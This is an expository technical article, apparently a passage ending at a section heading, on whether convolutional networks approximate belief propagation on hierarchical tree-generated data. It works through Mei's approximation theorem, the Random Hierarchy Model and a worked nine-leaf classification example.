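# Whether convolutional networks approximate belief propagation on hierarchical data

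## Tree-structured data, exact inference and the claims to be tested

Belief propagation is an algorithm that computes the probabilities of hidden quantities from the data they produced. When the quantities form a tree, the results are exact. A convolutional network is a type of artificial neural network, long the standard one for images, that reads small patches of its input, combines the results over larger and larger regions, and typically outputs a label. Both procedures gather evidence from small regions into larger ones. Several researchers have proposed that a convolutional network can approximate belief propagation on data with a hierarchical structure. Whether this is right depends on the data and on what "approximate" means.

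### How a tree generates data

A tree model generates data from the top down. It starts with a single symbol, the root, which is also the label of the data. The root generates a small group of children, each child generates its own group, and so on down to the last level of symbols, the leaves. An observer sees only the leaves. The symbols between the root and the leaves are the latent symbols.

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, illustrate this with a picture of a snow leopard. The label "snow leopard" generates large parts such as the head and the paws. The head generates ears, eyes and a mouth, and these generate the edges and other low-level features that make up the picture.

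Sentences fit the same scheme. In "the dog chased cats", the root "statement" generates a noun phrase and a verb phrase. The noun phrase generates "the" and "dog", and the verb phrase generates "chased" and "cats". The noun phrase could also have generated "a" and "bird". In tree models, different groups of children that the same parent symbol can generate are called synonyms, even if their meanings differ, so "the dog" and "a bird" are synonyms.

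A production rule is a permitted way for a parent symbol to generate a group of children, together with its probability. In the simplest setting, every parent has $s$ children and there are $L$ rounds of generation from root to leaves, which gives $s^L$ leaves. The toy sentence has $s = 2$ and $L = 2$, so it has four leaves. All nodes at the same level use the same rules, so two noun phrases at that level are expanded using the same list, wherever they are in the tree. Each node generates its children independently of what other nodes at its level generate, so any statistical link between two distant leaves comes through their common ancestors.

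Photographs do not literally arise this way. In *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models*, Mossel (2018) studied an earlier family of tree models with labels, inspired by the evolution of species, and warned that they were not appropriate for images or language. Real sentences also vary in length, and their words sit at different depths of the grammatical tree. The fixed tree is attractive because it is hierarchical and its best answer can be computed. Researchers can therefore compare a network's output with the correct probabilities, which no one has for photographs.

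Three inference tasks recur in this literature. In classification, the task is to infer the root from the leaves. In masked prediction, it is to infer one hidden leaf from the others. In denoising, random noise is added to all the leaves, and the task is to infer their clean values. Sclocchi and colleagues, for instance, encode a leaf with $v$ possible symbols as a list of $v$ numbers, with a one in the actual symbol's position and zeros elsewhere, then scale the numbers down and add Gaussian noise. Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it, have to solve this denoising task at every step.

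The marginal of a hidden symbol is the probability of each of its possible values, given everything observed. The ideal classifier and denoiser are called Bayes classifiers and Bayes denoisers. A Bayes classifier returns the true marginal of the root. A Bayes denoiser returns the true average of the clean signal given the noisy one, which is the best guess under squared error.

### Belief propagation

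Suppose we hide the word "dog" in the toy sentence. The neighbour "the" helps us infer it directly, since few pairs that begin with "the" are permitted. The words "chased cats" help indirectly. They suggest a verb phrase, which bears on what the root is, and the root bears on what sort of phrase stands on the left. This evidence therefore has to pass up the tree to the root and then down the other side.

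One could do this by brute force, listing every assignment of hidden symbols, weighting each by its probability and adding up, but this is infeasible for all but small trees. A tree with two children per node, ten levels and 32 symbols has 1,023 hidden nodes even when all its leaves are visible, so there are $32^{1023}$ possible assignments, a number with 1,540 digits.

Pearl's 1982 paper *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* described how to get the same answer from local steps. Each node keeps two summaries, one of how well each of its possible symbols explains the leaves below it and one of how probable each symbol is given the rest of the tree. In the upward pass, messages run from the leaves to the root. A node multiplies the messages from its children and uses the rule probabilities to convert the result into a message about its parent's symbol. In the downward pass, messages run from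 the root to the leaves and give each node the evidence from outside its own branch. The product of a node's two summaries, rescaled to sum to one, is its marginal.

The summaries lose no information because, given the symbol at a node, the leaves below it are independent of everything outside that node's subtree. A list with one number per possible symbol therefore captures everything those leaves can contribute to inference about the rest of the tree. Pearl's proof uses this fact in an induction from the leaves up. The upward summaries are correct at the leaves, and if they are correct at all the children of a node, they are correct at the node, because the evidence below different children is independent given the parent. A second induction, from the root down, shows that the downward summaries are correct too.

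Pearl also had to prevent a feedback loop. Stronger belief in a disease raises the expectation of a symptom, and stronger belief in the symptom raises belief in the disease, so two nodes that simply exchanged their beliefs could reinforce each other until both reached certainty. His algorithm keeps the two summaries separate and divides out a child's contribution to its parent's belief before passing that belief down to the child. New evidence then crosses the tree once and stops. This is not guaranteed on a graph with loops, where evidence can return by another route and be counted twice.

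Exact inference takes little computation. Pearl gives $2n^2 + mn + 2n$ multiplications per update for a node with $n$ possible symbols and $m$ children. With 32 symbols and two children, that is 2,176 multiplications, so two passes over the 2,047 nodes of the ten-level tree take fewer than ten million. The total grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes.

Pearl assumed that siblings are independent given their parent, so his version covers only factorised rules. Ordinary noun phrases violate this assumption. If a noun phrase can generate "the dogs" and "a bird" but never "a dogs", its two children depend on each other. Sclocchi and colleagues handle such joint rules by adding a node for each application of a rule, connected to the parent and all its children. The enlarged graph is still a tree, so the algorithm remains exact. The only drawback is that the message at each added node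 is a sum over whole groups of children, whereas Pearl could treat the children one by one.

### Three versions of the tree model

Most of the evidence on neural networks and belief propagation comes from three tree models. They differ in ways that affect how far a result on one applies to the others.

*U-Nets as Belief Propagation* (Mei, 2024), which contains the main theorems about convolutional networks, uses what Mei calls a generative hierarchical model. Its rules are factorised, and any parent symbol can generate any child symbol, though perhaps rarely, so any root could have produced any string of leaves. Even a perfect classifier therefore gives each possible label a probability strictly between zero and one.

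The Random Hierarchy Model is close to the opposite. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced it to study how many examples deep networks need. Four numbers describe it:

- $v$, the number of symbols available at each level;
- $m$, the number of synonyms, that is, of different groups of children that each symbol can generate;
- $s$, the number of children in a group;
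- $L$, the number of levels of rules.

(A fifth, $n_c$, gives the number of classes where that differs from $v$. Readers who go to the papers should know that Mei uses $m$ for the number of children.)

To set up one instance of the model, one deals out groups at random: each symbol receives $m$ of the $v^s$ conceivable groups, and no group goes to two different symbols. Each level gets its own table of rules, and the tables then stay fixed while the model generates data. A symbol picks among its $m$ groups with equal probability. Since every group has only one possible parent, $mv$ cannot exceed $v^s$. The fraction of groups that are in use at all is

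$$f = \frac{mv}{v^s} = \frac{m}{v^{s-1}}.$$

With $v = 32$, $m = 8$ and $s = 2$, values that Sclocchi and colleagues use, $f$ is one quarter, so three pairs in four never occur. The fraction of strings that are legal shrinks as the tree gets deeper. At a depth of three levels, only one string of eight leaves in 16,384 is legal. Each class still contains $m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$ legal strings, where $d = s^L$ is the number of leaves, or about two million for eight leaves. If $f = 1$, every string is legal and the leaves show little structure.

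The tables need not be dealt at random. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) takes them as given and requires only that they look random enough in certain respects. The one-parent condition does matter for the comparison with belief propagation. If the leaves are clean, anyone who has the tables can look up the parent of each group, then the parents of those parents, and so determine the root with certainty. Every marginal is then zero or one, and uncertainty enters only with noise or masking.

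*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) keeps the one-parent condition but drops equal probabilities. Its trees are binary. Every possible pair of child symbols can occur, and each parent symbol produces an equal share of the pairs, which is four of the sixteen in the paper's four-symbol experiments. Each pair has a weight $e^{\sigma\xi}$, where $\xi$ is a Gaussian random number, and the weights are rescaled so that each parent's four probabilities sum to one. Before rescaling, the weights follow a log-normal distribution, hence the name "log-normal tree model". The same probability table is used at every level.

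Here the structure comes from unequal probabilities, whereas in the Random Hierarchy Model it comes from the missing groups. If $\sigma$ is zero, all pairs are equally likely, and if the root is also uniform, the leaves are independent random symbols. The visible part of the sequence would then give a network no information about a masked leaf, even though the full set of leaves would still determine the root.

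| | Generative hierarchical model (Mei) | Random Hierarchy Model (Cagnetta and colleagues) | Log-normal tree model (Garnier-Brun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children of one parent | independent given the parent | generated jointly | generated jointly |
| Rule probabilities | may differ, none is zero | $1/m$ for each of $m$ rules | unequal, from log-normal weights |
| Groups that never occur | none | a fraction $1 - f$ | none |
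| Possible parents of a group | every symbol | at most one | exactly one |
| Rule tables | one per level | one per level | one for the whole tree |
| Children per node | $m$ in Mei's notation | $s$ | 2 |
| Root, given clean leaves | uncertain | certain | certain |

Mei's assumptions exclude the other two models. If every symbol can generate every child, and the children are independent, then every symbol is a possible parent of every group, which violates the one-parent condition. A theorem about his model therefore does not apply to the Random Hierarchy Model without further argument, although belief propagation is exact on all three models.

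### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network computes in layers. Its basic component is a filter, a small set of weights that computes a weighted sum of the values in one patch of the input and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The network applies the same filter at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner of an image responds to it in every corner, and the number of weights does not grow with the size of the image. Pooling merges neighbouring outputs into one, for example by averaging them, so that filters in the next layer cover a larger region of the original input. Ren and colleagues design a version that matches the tree. Its patches do not overlap, each contains exactly $s$ entries, and each layer replaces a patch with a single vector. With $s = 2$, eight leaves become four vectors, then two, then one. The network's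 connections follow the generating tree from the leaves to the root. In practical networks, patches usually overlap, and the designers don't know where the boundaries of the tree lie, or whether there is a tree. Mei notes that his "ConvNet" also differs somewhat from practical networks.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has no such funnel. It turns each leaf into a vector, adds a code for the leaf's position, and keeps one vector per position from the first layer to the last. In each layer, an attention step computes a score for every pair of positions from their vectors, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds to each vector a weighted average of information from all positions. A small ordinary network then processes each position separately. In the transformers of Garnier-Brun and colleagues, each position can attend to all the others, unlike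 in many language models, where it can attend only to earlier ones. For a sequence of sixteen leaves, each attention step in their networks produces a 16 by 16 table of weights, and nothing in the architecture favours pairing position 1 with position 2 over pairing it with position 15. Training can produce weights that follow the tree, but the tree is not visible in the architecture itself, a contrast with convolutional filters that Garnier-Brun and colleagues point out.

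### What "implements belief propagation" can mean

Someone who writes that a network implements belief propagation may be making any of four claims, and people slide between them easily.

The most modest claim is that suitable weights exist. An approximation result proves this by showing that, for a network of a stated size, some setting of the weights brings the output within a stated distance of the exact answer. The size matters because a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function. A network with one unit for every possible string of leaves would reproduce belief propagation, but it would be too large to be practical. Mei's theorems are about networks that approximate belief propagation efficiently.

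Another claim is that enough data would identify those weights, or equivalent ones. This claim concerns sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error. The usual theorem shows that, among all networks of a certain size, the one that best fits the examples makes predictions close to those of the Bayes classifier or denoiser. Mei also proves bounds of this type. They assume that the best-fitting network has been found, and he does not consider how to find it.

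The two previous claims don't establish that gradient training finds such weights. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the training error, and it could settle on worse ones. Ren and colleagues prove a positive result for the Random Hierarchy Model, using a convolutional network trained one layer at a time. However, their network learns to predict labels from clean leaves, where the exact probabilities are all zero or one. The theorem is therefore good evidence that training can discover the hierarchy, but much weaker evidence about the handling of uncertainty, which is the main purpose of belief propagation.

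The most ambitious claim is that trained networks compute their outputs by approximate belief propagation, and only measurements on trained networks can support it. High accuracy is not enough, because on clean data from the Random Hierarchy Model every accurate classifier agrees with belief propagation, even one that looks up groups in a table and never handles a probability. A better test is to mask the leaves or add noise to them and check whether the network is calibrated, that is, whether its output probabilities match the true ones, not only whether its top answer is right. Even a perfect match would not show how the network computes the probabilities, since different arithmetic can give the same result. To find out, one has to check whether the intermediate layers carry the same information as belief propagation's messages at the corresponding level.

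The theory and the published evidence for this last claim concern different architectures. Sclocchi and colleagues pointed out that the layout of the U-Net, a convolutional network with a contracting and an expanding half, resembles the two passes of belief propagation, but they left open whether the function a trained U-Net learns approximates the algorithm. Garnier-Brun and colleagues compared trained networks with the exact marginals, but they used transformers.

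## How belief propagation climbs the tree, and how a convolutional network copies it

Inferring a tree's label requires only the upward pass of belief propagation, because every leaf lies below the root. The comparison with a convolutional classifier therefore involves only one recursion, applied once per level.

### The upward recursion

In Mei's model the rules are factorised, so each child has its own rule table. Let $\psi_i(x,a)$ be the probability that the $i$-th child of a node has symbol $a$ when the node has symbol $x$. Within a level, first and second children can have different tables.

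Every node $u$ has a belief $\nu_u$, a list with one number per symbol. At a leaf, the belief is one for the observed symbol and zero for the others. At a node with children $c_1, \dots, c_s$ it is

$$\nu_u(x) \;\propto\; \prod_{i=1}^{s} \; \sum_{a} \psi_i(x,a)\, \nu_{c_i}(a),$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that one then rescales the list to sum to one.

The inner sum adds the child's beliefs in each symbol that child $i$ might have, weighted by the rule. The result is, up to a constant, the probability of the leaves below that child if the parent has symbol $x$. The product multiplies these results across the children.

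If the labels have equal prior probabilities, the root's belief is the Bayes classifier's answer. Otherwise, these probabilities enter as one more factor, which Mei absorbs into the top-level rules. A belief below the root ignores the leaves outside its node's subtree, so it is not yet a marginal.

Mei first writes the recursion as a sum over all combinations of child symbols. Factorised rules turn this sum into a product of separate sums, one for each child. With 32 symbols and three children, each parent symbol then needs 96 terms instead of 32,768.

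### The same recursion in logarithms

Networks add more readily than they multiply, so the next step is to take logarithms. Let $h_u$ be the list of log-beliefs at node $u$, up to an added constant. The recursion then has three lines:

$$q_{c_i} = f_i(h_{c_i}), \qquad f_i(h)_x = \log \sum_a \psi_i(x,a)\, e^{h_a},$$

$$h_u = \mathrm{normalize}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{s} q_{c_i}\Big),$$

$$P(\text{root} = y \mid \text{leaves}) = \mathrm{softmax}(h_{\text{root}})_y.$$

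(Mei's index for the parent's symbol is $s$, which would clash with the number of children.)

The function $f_i$ turns log-beliefs back into beliefs, applies the rule table and takes the logarithm of the result. For a leaf with symbol $a$, it returns the numbers $\log \psi_i(x,a)$. The normalisation subtracts the largest entry from every entry. The softmax exponentiates the entries and rescales them to sum to one.

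This rewriting is exact. Mei proves that the softmax of $h_u$ equals the belief $\nu_u$ at every node above the leaves. The equality would hold even without the normalisation, because adding a constant to every entry does not change a softmax. Mei keeps the normalisation because it sets the largest entry to zero, so every exponential lies between zero and one and the errors of an approximation are easier to control.

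### The network, line by line

Mei's convolutional classifier has the same three lines with one substitution. In place of each $f_i$ it has a small neural network,

$$\mathrm{NN}_i(h) = W_{1,i}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{2,i}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{3,i}\,[h;1])\big),$$

where the $W$s are matrices of weights, the appended 1 supplies a constant offset, and ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

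Two rounds of ReLU are enough because $f_i$ applies exponentials, then a weighted sum, then a logarithm. A weighted sum of ReLU units is piecewise linear, and with enough pieces it can approximate the exponential in the first round and the logarithm in the second. The weighted sum between them is linear, so Mei's construction stores the rule table in the middle matrix $W_{2,i}$.

The bottom layer differs slightly because its input at each leaf is a single number that identifies the leaf's symbol. In this layer, three ReLU units per symbol form a bump that equals one at that symbol and zero at the others. Mei's approximation theorem addresses how many units the whole construction needs for a given accuracy.

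| Belief propagation, in logarithms | Mei's convolutional network |
|---|---|
| log-belief $h_u$, one number per symbol | vector of values at one position |
| $f_i$, applied to each child | small network $\mathrm{NN}_i$, applied at each position |
| same rules for all nodes at a level | same weights for all patches in a layer |
| sum over the children of a node | pooling over a patch |
| subtraction of the largest entry | normalisation layer |
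| one level of the tree | one layer |
| leaves below a node | receptive field |
| softmax at the root | softmax at the output |

If every node at a level generates its children from the same tables of rules, the function that reverses those rules is the same everywhere on that level, so the network can share weights across positions instead of learning the same function separately at each one. The weights are shared by rank within the patch, so all first children pass through $\mathrm{NN}_1$ and all second children through $\mathrm{NN}_2$. If the content of one patch moves to another, the computation moves with it. This does not hold for a shift by a single position, which turns first children into second children.

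Pooling corresponds to the product over children, which the logarithm has turned into a sum. In this network it adds up independent pieces of evidence about one hidden symbol, whereas the usual account is that pooling discards the exact position of a feature.

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input that can affect it. A position in the first layer after the input depends on $s$ leaves, a position in the second on $s^2$, and so on, matching the number of leaves below the corresponding node of the tree. The number of children may differ between levels. Mei draws a tree whose levels have 18, 9, 3 and 1 nodes, from the leaves up, beside a network whose layers shrink in the same steps.

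One can therefore draw the tree from the filters' patch widths alone and tell which leaves combine first. Under the correspondence, each vector should contain the log-belief about the latent symbol at its node. With Mei's constructed weights, one could also look up the production rules in the matrices.

A trained network may be harder to interpret, because it could store the same log-beliefs with the symbols in a different order, or as mixtures spread over many units, and still give identical outputs. The weights determine how each unit combines the evidence that the wiring lets it receive. Mei makes the corresponding prediction for the layers of U-Nets and calls it a hypothesis that others could check in pre-trained networks.

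### Nine leaves, worked through

A small tree with two symbols, 1 and 2, shows what the recursion does that simpler methods cannot. The tree has two levels of rules, with three hidden nodes below the root and three leaves below each hidden node, for nine leaves in total. Each child copies its parent's symbol with probability 0.8 and takes the other symbol with probability 0.2. The root is equally likely to be 1 or 2.

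Suppose the leaves are (1,1,2) (1,1,2) (2,2,2), with brackets around siblings. For the first group, the product over the leaves is $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.128$ if their parent is 1 and $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.032$ if it is 2. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the parent's belief, (0.8, 0.2). The second group gives the same belief. For the third, the products are 0.008 and 0.512, so the belief is about (0.015, 0.985).

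One more round leads to the root. A middle node with belief (0.8, 0.2) contributes

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

to root value 1 and $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$ to root value 2. The node above (2,2,2) contributes about 0.209 and 0.791. Multiplying the three contributions gives

$$0.68 \times 0.68 \times 0.209 \approx 0.0967 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.32 \times 0.32 \times 0.791 \approx 0.0810,$$

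and rescaling gives root value 1 a probability of about 0.544. Five of the nine leaves are 2s, yet the root is more likely to be 1.

The same four 1s and five 2s can be rearranged as (1,1,1) (1,2,2) (2,2,2). The contributions of the first and last groups now cancel exactly, so the middle group alone sets the probabilities. The probability of root value 1 falls to 0.32, and root value 2 becomes the most likely, at 0.68. Any classifier that only counts symbols returns the same output for both strings, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

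The logarithmic form shows where the difference arises. With two symbols, only the log-odds $t = h(1) - h(2)$ matter. Each leaf adds or subtracts $\log 4 \approx 1.386$ at its parent. The function $f$ then converts the parent's log-odds into a contribution to the root,

$$g(t) = \log \frac{0.8\,e^{t} + 0.2}{0.2\,e^{t} + 0.8}.$$

| Group of leaves | Log-odds of their parent | Contribution to the root |
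|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | +4.159 | +1.330 |
| (1,1,2) | +1.386 | +0.754 |
| (1,2,2) | −1.386 | −0.754 |
| (2,2,2) | −4.159 | −1.330 |

The first string gives $0.754 + 0.754 - 1.330 = 0.178$, and the second gives $1.330 - 0.754 - 1.330 = -0.754$. A softmax turns these into 0.544 and 0.32.

A unanimous group produces three times the log-odds at its parent that a divided group does, but less than twice the effect on the root, because the parent copies the root only 80 per cent of the time. Even certainty about the parent could change the odds on the root by no more than a factor of four. The curve $g$ flattens out at that limit, so two mild majorities can outweigh one unanimous group.

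If $g$ were a straight line, the root's log-odds would be proportional to the number of 1s minus the number of 2s. That difference is minus one for both strings, so the grouping would have no effect. The inference therefore needs the nonlinearity between the levels. Mossel uses the same weakness of linear rules to prove that, on a related family of trees, there is a range of parameters in which belief propagation is very likely to recover the root, while the estimates of one-layer networks have an exponentially small correlation with it.

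Counting is the right method for a flatter model, in which all leaves are independent given the root. Garnier-Brun and colleagues point out that the best classifier for such a model multiplies one factor per leaf. In the nine-leaf tree, a single leaf agrees with the root with probability 0.68. A classifier that treated the leaves as independent given the root would give root value 1 a probability of 0.32 for both strings. That happens to be right for the second string, but for the first the classifier would pick the wrong root.

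The example also shows why the network's patches must line up with the tree. If the patches start one leaf too late on the first string and wrap around at the end, the network reads (1,2,1) (1,2,2) (2,2,1). One patch now has mostly 1s and two have mostly 2s, so the network returns 0.32 instead of 0.544, even though its weights are correct. In Mei's theory, the architecture has the correct boundaries built in, so this error cannot occur.

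The idea that message passing can take the form of a convolutional network is older than Mei's theorem. *Hierarchical compositional feature learning* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Liu and colleagues, 2016) describes a model of binary images in which each feature is an arrangement of features from the layer below. Inference uses max-product message passing, a relative of belief propagation that looks for the single best explanation of the data. The researchers reported that fast classification in their model has exactly the form of a convolutional network with linear activations and binary weights, although the learned features looked very different from a convolutional network's.

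Max-product replaces the sum inside $f$ with its largest term, which makes the probabilities in the nine-leaf tree less accurate. For the first string, the best explanation with root value 1 is four times as probable as the best one with root value 2. Rescaled, that ratio would give root value 1 a probability of 0.8, but the true probability is 0.544. For the second string, max-product would give 0.2 instead of 0.32. It prefers the right root both times but is overconfident, because it ignores the less likely ways the same leaves could have arisen. Matching max-product is therefore a weaker result than matching belief propagation when calibration matters.

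### Joint rules and the whole patch

The calculation so far multiplies a separate contribution from each child to get the parent's belief, which fails when a rule generates the children jointly. Suppose that parent symbol X generates the pairs (1,1) and (2,2), each with probability one half, and Y generates (1,2) and (2,1) in the same way. The pair identifies the parent with certainty, but each child alone is equally likely to be 1 or 2 under either parent. The sum for each child is therefore one half whatever the leaf, and the product of these sums is the same for X and Y.

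Written out, the sum over whole groups that Sclocchi and colleagues use for joint rules is

$$\nu_u(x) \;\propto\; \sum_{a_1,\dots,a_s} \psi(x; a_1,\dots,a_s) \prod_{i=1}^{s} \nu_{c_i}(a_i).$$

In the Random Hierarchy Model, the allowed groups are equally likely, so $\psi$ can be one for every group that $x$ generates and zero for all others. If each child in the small example has belief 0.9 in the value 1, then X receives $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ and Y receives 0.18.

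Both kinds of update can occur in one tree. Garnier-Brun and colleagues study variants of their model in which the nodes at a chosen level are independent given the root, while the pairs below that level are still drawn jointly. The upward pass for these variants uses the sum over pairs in the lower part of the tree and a product of single-child sums at the root, as in Mei's recursion.

Joint rules bring the algorithm closer to ordinary convolution. A standard filter computes a weighted sum over the whole patch before applying a nonlinearity, whereas Mei's layer transforms each child separately and then adds the results. Mei acknowledges this difference but calls the layer convolutional because it applies the same function at corresponding positions of every patch. A standard layer could imitate Mei's layer with filters whose weights are zero for all children but one. Joint rules also require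 nonzero weights for the other children.

Taking logarithms of the joint update, again up to an added constant, makes this concrete:

$$h_u(x) = \log \sum_{a_1,\dots,a_s} \psi(x; a_1,\dots,a_s)\; e^{\,h_{c_1}(a_1) + \cdots + h_{c_s}(a_s)}.$$

The exponent is a sum of one entry from each child's list. A standard convolutional filter can compute this sum by giving weight one to $s$ places in the patch and zero to the rest. There is one filter for each group of children that can occur. The network then applies the exponential to the filter outputs, uses a second set of weights to add up the results for the groups that belong to each parent, and takes the logarithm. Separate pooling is no longer necessary, because the filter merges the children.

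For the Random Hierarchy Model with 32 symbols, eight synonyms per symbol and pairs of children, this takes 256 filters, one for each allowed pair. Each filter takes the 64 numbers in its patch as input, and each parent symbol's value combines the outputs of eight filters. If every group could occur, pairs would require 1,024 filters and triples 32,768. Joint rules therefore suit small patches, or rule tables in which most groups are missing.

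The nonlinearity between the two sets of weights is again necessary. Cagnetta and colleagues note that a single linear transformation of the input cannot in general give all synonyms the same representation. In the example with X and Y, if a weighted sum of the leaves gives X's pairs, (1,1) and (2,2), the same total, then the totals for Y's pairs, (1,2) and (2,1), must average to that total. So no choice of weights can give both of X's pairs one total and both of Y's pairs a different one.

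When the leaves have no noise, the joint update in the Random Hierarchy Model just looks up each group's only possible parent. The belief in every other symbol is then exactly zero and its logarithm is infinite, so the logarithmic form works only if the leaves are noisy or the beliefs are kept above some positive minimum.

Sclocchi and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network whose layout matched the tree, which had seven levels and 128 leaves. After 300,000 examples, it classified 99.2 per cent of test strings correctly. Convolutional networks can apparently handle joint rules in practice, although accuracy on clean leaves does not test how they deal with uncertainty.

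As the joint update shows, convolutional networks do not need factorised rules to approximate belief propagation, provided that their filters cover whole patches. Mei calls these rules "essential" for the approximation, but they are essential only to his layer, in which each small network receives input from only one child, and to his error bound, which assumes them.

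## The approximation theorem for classification

With enough units, the small ReLU networks in Mei's convolutional classifier can approximate the functions $f_i$ of belief propagation to any accuracy. But errors at each level of the tree carry up to the next, so a deep tree might need impractically large networks to keep the final error small.

### Two assumptions and a bound

The theorem makes two assumptions about the rules. They must be factorised, so that each child has its own table $\psi_i(x,a)$, and there must be a number $K$ such that every entry of every table satisfies

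$$\frac{1}{K} \le \psi_i(x,a) \le K.$$

The entries need not be probabilities, because multiplying a whole table by a constant does not change the distribution of the data. But no entry can be zero, and a child symbol that is very rare under some parent makes $K$ large.

Let $v$ be the number of symbols, $d$ the number of leaves and $L$ the number of levels of rules. (Mei writes $S$ for $v$.) For any error $\delta > 0$, give each small network

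$$D = 4\left\lceil \frac{v^2 K^2 d\, 3^L}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

units in each round of ReLU. Then there are weights such that, for every string of leaves $x$ and every label $y$,

$$\big|\log P(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{net}}(y \mid x)\big| \le \delta,$$

where $P$ is the Bayes classifier. The size of these weights grows at most polynomially in the same quantities. This is Theorem 3 in Mei's preprint of 2024. In the version that Mei published at the ICLR conference in 2025 it is Theorem 4, and the outline of the proof has moved to an appendix, but the assumptions and the constants are the same.

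Since the error is a difference of logarithms, it is a relative error. With $\delta = 0.1$, the network's probability for each label is within about 10 per cent of the true one, even for a label with a true probability of one in a million. The theorem therefore guarantees calibration on every input, not just on average. It does not guarantee that the network ranks the most probable label first. In the nine-leaf example with the leaves (1,1,2) (1,1,2) (2,2,2), root value 1 has a probability of 0.544. With an error of 0.1, the network can return anything from 0.496 to 0.588, so it may rank root value 2 first.

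### How errors travel up the tree

The proof first approximates the exponential inside $f_i$. Since the largest entry of a normalised list is zero, the network needs $e^x$ only for $x \le 0$. Mei replaces it with a piecewise linear curve whose corners lie where $e^x$ takes equally spaced values. For an accuracy of 0.1, these values are 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and the curve is flat at 0.1 to the left of the first corner. Within each segment, both curves rise between the same two heights, so they differ by at most 0.1. An accuracy of $\eta$ takes about $1/\eta$ units.

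The approximation is exact at $x = 0$, so the largest entry contributes at least $1/K$ to the weighted sum inside the logarithm. The sum therefore never falls below $1/K$, and with $v$ terms it never exceeds $vK$. ReLU units can approximate the logarithm on this interval in the same way. Without a lower bound on the rules, the sum could come arbitrarily close to zero, where the logarithm falls without limit, and no fixed number of units would be enough.

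An error of $\eta$ in every exponential changes the weighted sum by at most $vK\eta$. The slope of the logarithm is at most $K$ on this interval, so the result changes by at most $vK^2\eta$. This explains the $K^2$ in the width and one of the two factors of $v$. The other factor of $v$ comes from giving each symbol its own set of units.

Now suppose that each small network is accurate to within $\delta'$ when its input is correct. Its input usually isn't, since it comes from the level below, and three operations act on the inherited error:

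- The function $f_i$ does not enlarge it. The derivatives of each output with respect to the entries of $h$ are positive and sum to one, so a change in the output is a weighted average of the changes in the entries.
- Summing over $s$ children multiplies it by at most $s$.
- Normalisation at most doubles it, because the largest entry, which the network subtracts from all the others, may itself be wrong.

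If the children's lists are wrong by at most $e$, the parent's list is therefore wrong by at most $2s(e + \delta')$. The leaves have no error. In a tree with two levels and three children per node, the bound is $6\delta'$ at the middle nodes and $6(6\delta' + \delta') = 42\delta'$ at the root. Mei rounds this growth up to a factor of $2s+1$ per level. With $s_\ell$ children per node at level $\ell$, and because $2s+1 \le 3s$, the total factor is at most

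$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}(2s_\ell+1) \;\le\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} 3s_\ell \;=\; 3^L d.$$

It is then enough to make each small network accurate to $\delta/(3^L d)$, which gives the width in the theorem. The last normalisation and the softmax at the root could each double the error, but the softmax output does not depend on the constant that the normalisation subtracts, so only one of the two doublings counts.

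### The bound in numbers

For the nine-leaf tree, $v = 2$, $d = 9$ and $L = 2$. The smallest rule probability is 0.2, so $K = 5$. With $\delta = 0.1$ the width is

$$D = 4 \times \frac{4 \times 25 \times 9 \times 9}{0.1} = 324{,}000.$$

The proof needs only 162,003 units; the theorem's figure is rounded up. A network of the stated width has up to 630 billion weights. Yet the tree has only 512 possible strings of leaves, so a table with 512 rows could hold the exact answers.

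In fact, a width of four is enough. The log-odds $t$ at a middle node can take only four values, $\pm 1.386$ and $\pm 4.159$, and the curve

$$0.544\,t \;-\; 0.336\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 1.386) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t - 1.386)\big]$$

agrees with the true function $g$ at all four. The linear term takes two ReLU units and each corner takes one. The resulting network has the form that Mei prescribes and matches the Bayes classifier exactly on all 512 strings.

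Some of the gap arises because the theorem has to cover every rule table with the same $K$, but some of it is avoidable. Multiplying the tables by 2.5 turns 0.8 and 0.2 into 2 and 0.5, so $K$ can be 2 instead of 5, which reduces the width to 51,840. The number of units is also higher than necessary. The error from replacing a smooth curve with a straight segment shrinks with the square of the segment's length, so a better choice of corners needs only on the order of $1/\sqrt{\eta}$ units instead of $1/\eta$.

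The factor $3^L$ can also be removed. Adding a constant to every entry of $h$ adds the same constant to every entry of $f_i(h)$, which does not change the softmax. If we therefore measure all errors up to an added constant, normalisation does not enlarge them. The errors at the root add up to at most $\delta'$ times the number of nodes below it, and the softmax at most doubles that. For the nine-leaf tree, the factor multiplying $\delta'$ is 24 instead of 81. If every node has at least two children, it is less than $4d$.

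These savings do not affect Mei's main point, which is about growth. In the table, the tree gets deeper while $v = 2$, $K = 5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and the three children per node stay fixed.

| Leaves | Width in the theorem | Weights (at most) | Possible strings of leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 324,000 | $6.3 \times 10^{11}$ | 512 |
| 27 | 2,916,000 | $7.7 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{8}$ |
| 81 | 26,244,000 | $8.3 \times 10^{15}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ |

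The table of answers is still smaller than the network at 27 leaves, but at 81 leaves it has about 300 million times as many rows as the network has weights. The theorem is useless for deciding how large a network to build, but it proves that the required size grows polynomially with the number of leaves, while the number of inputs grows exponentially.

### How many examples identify the weights

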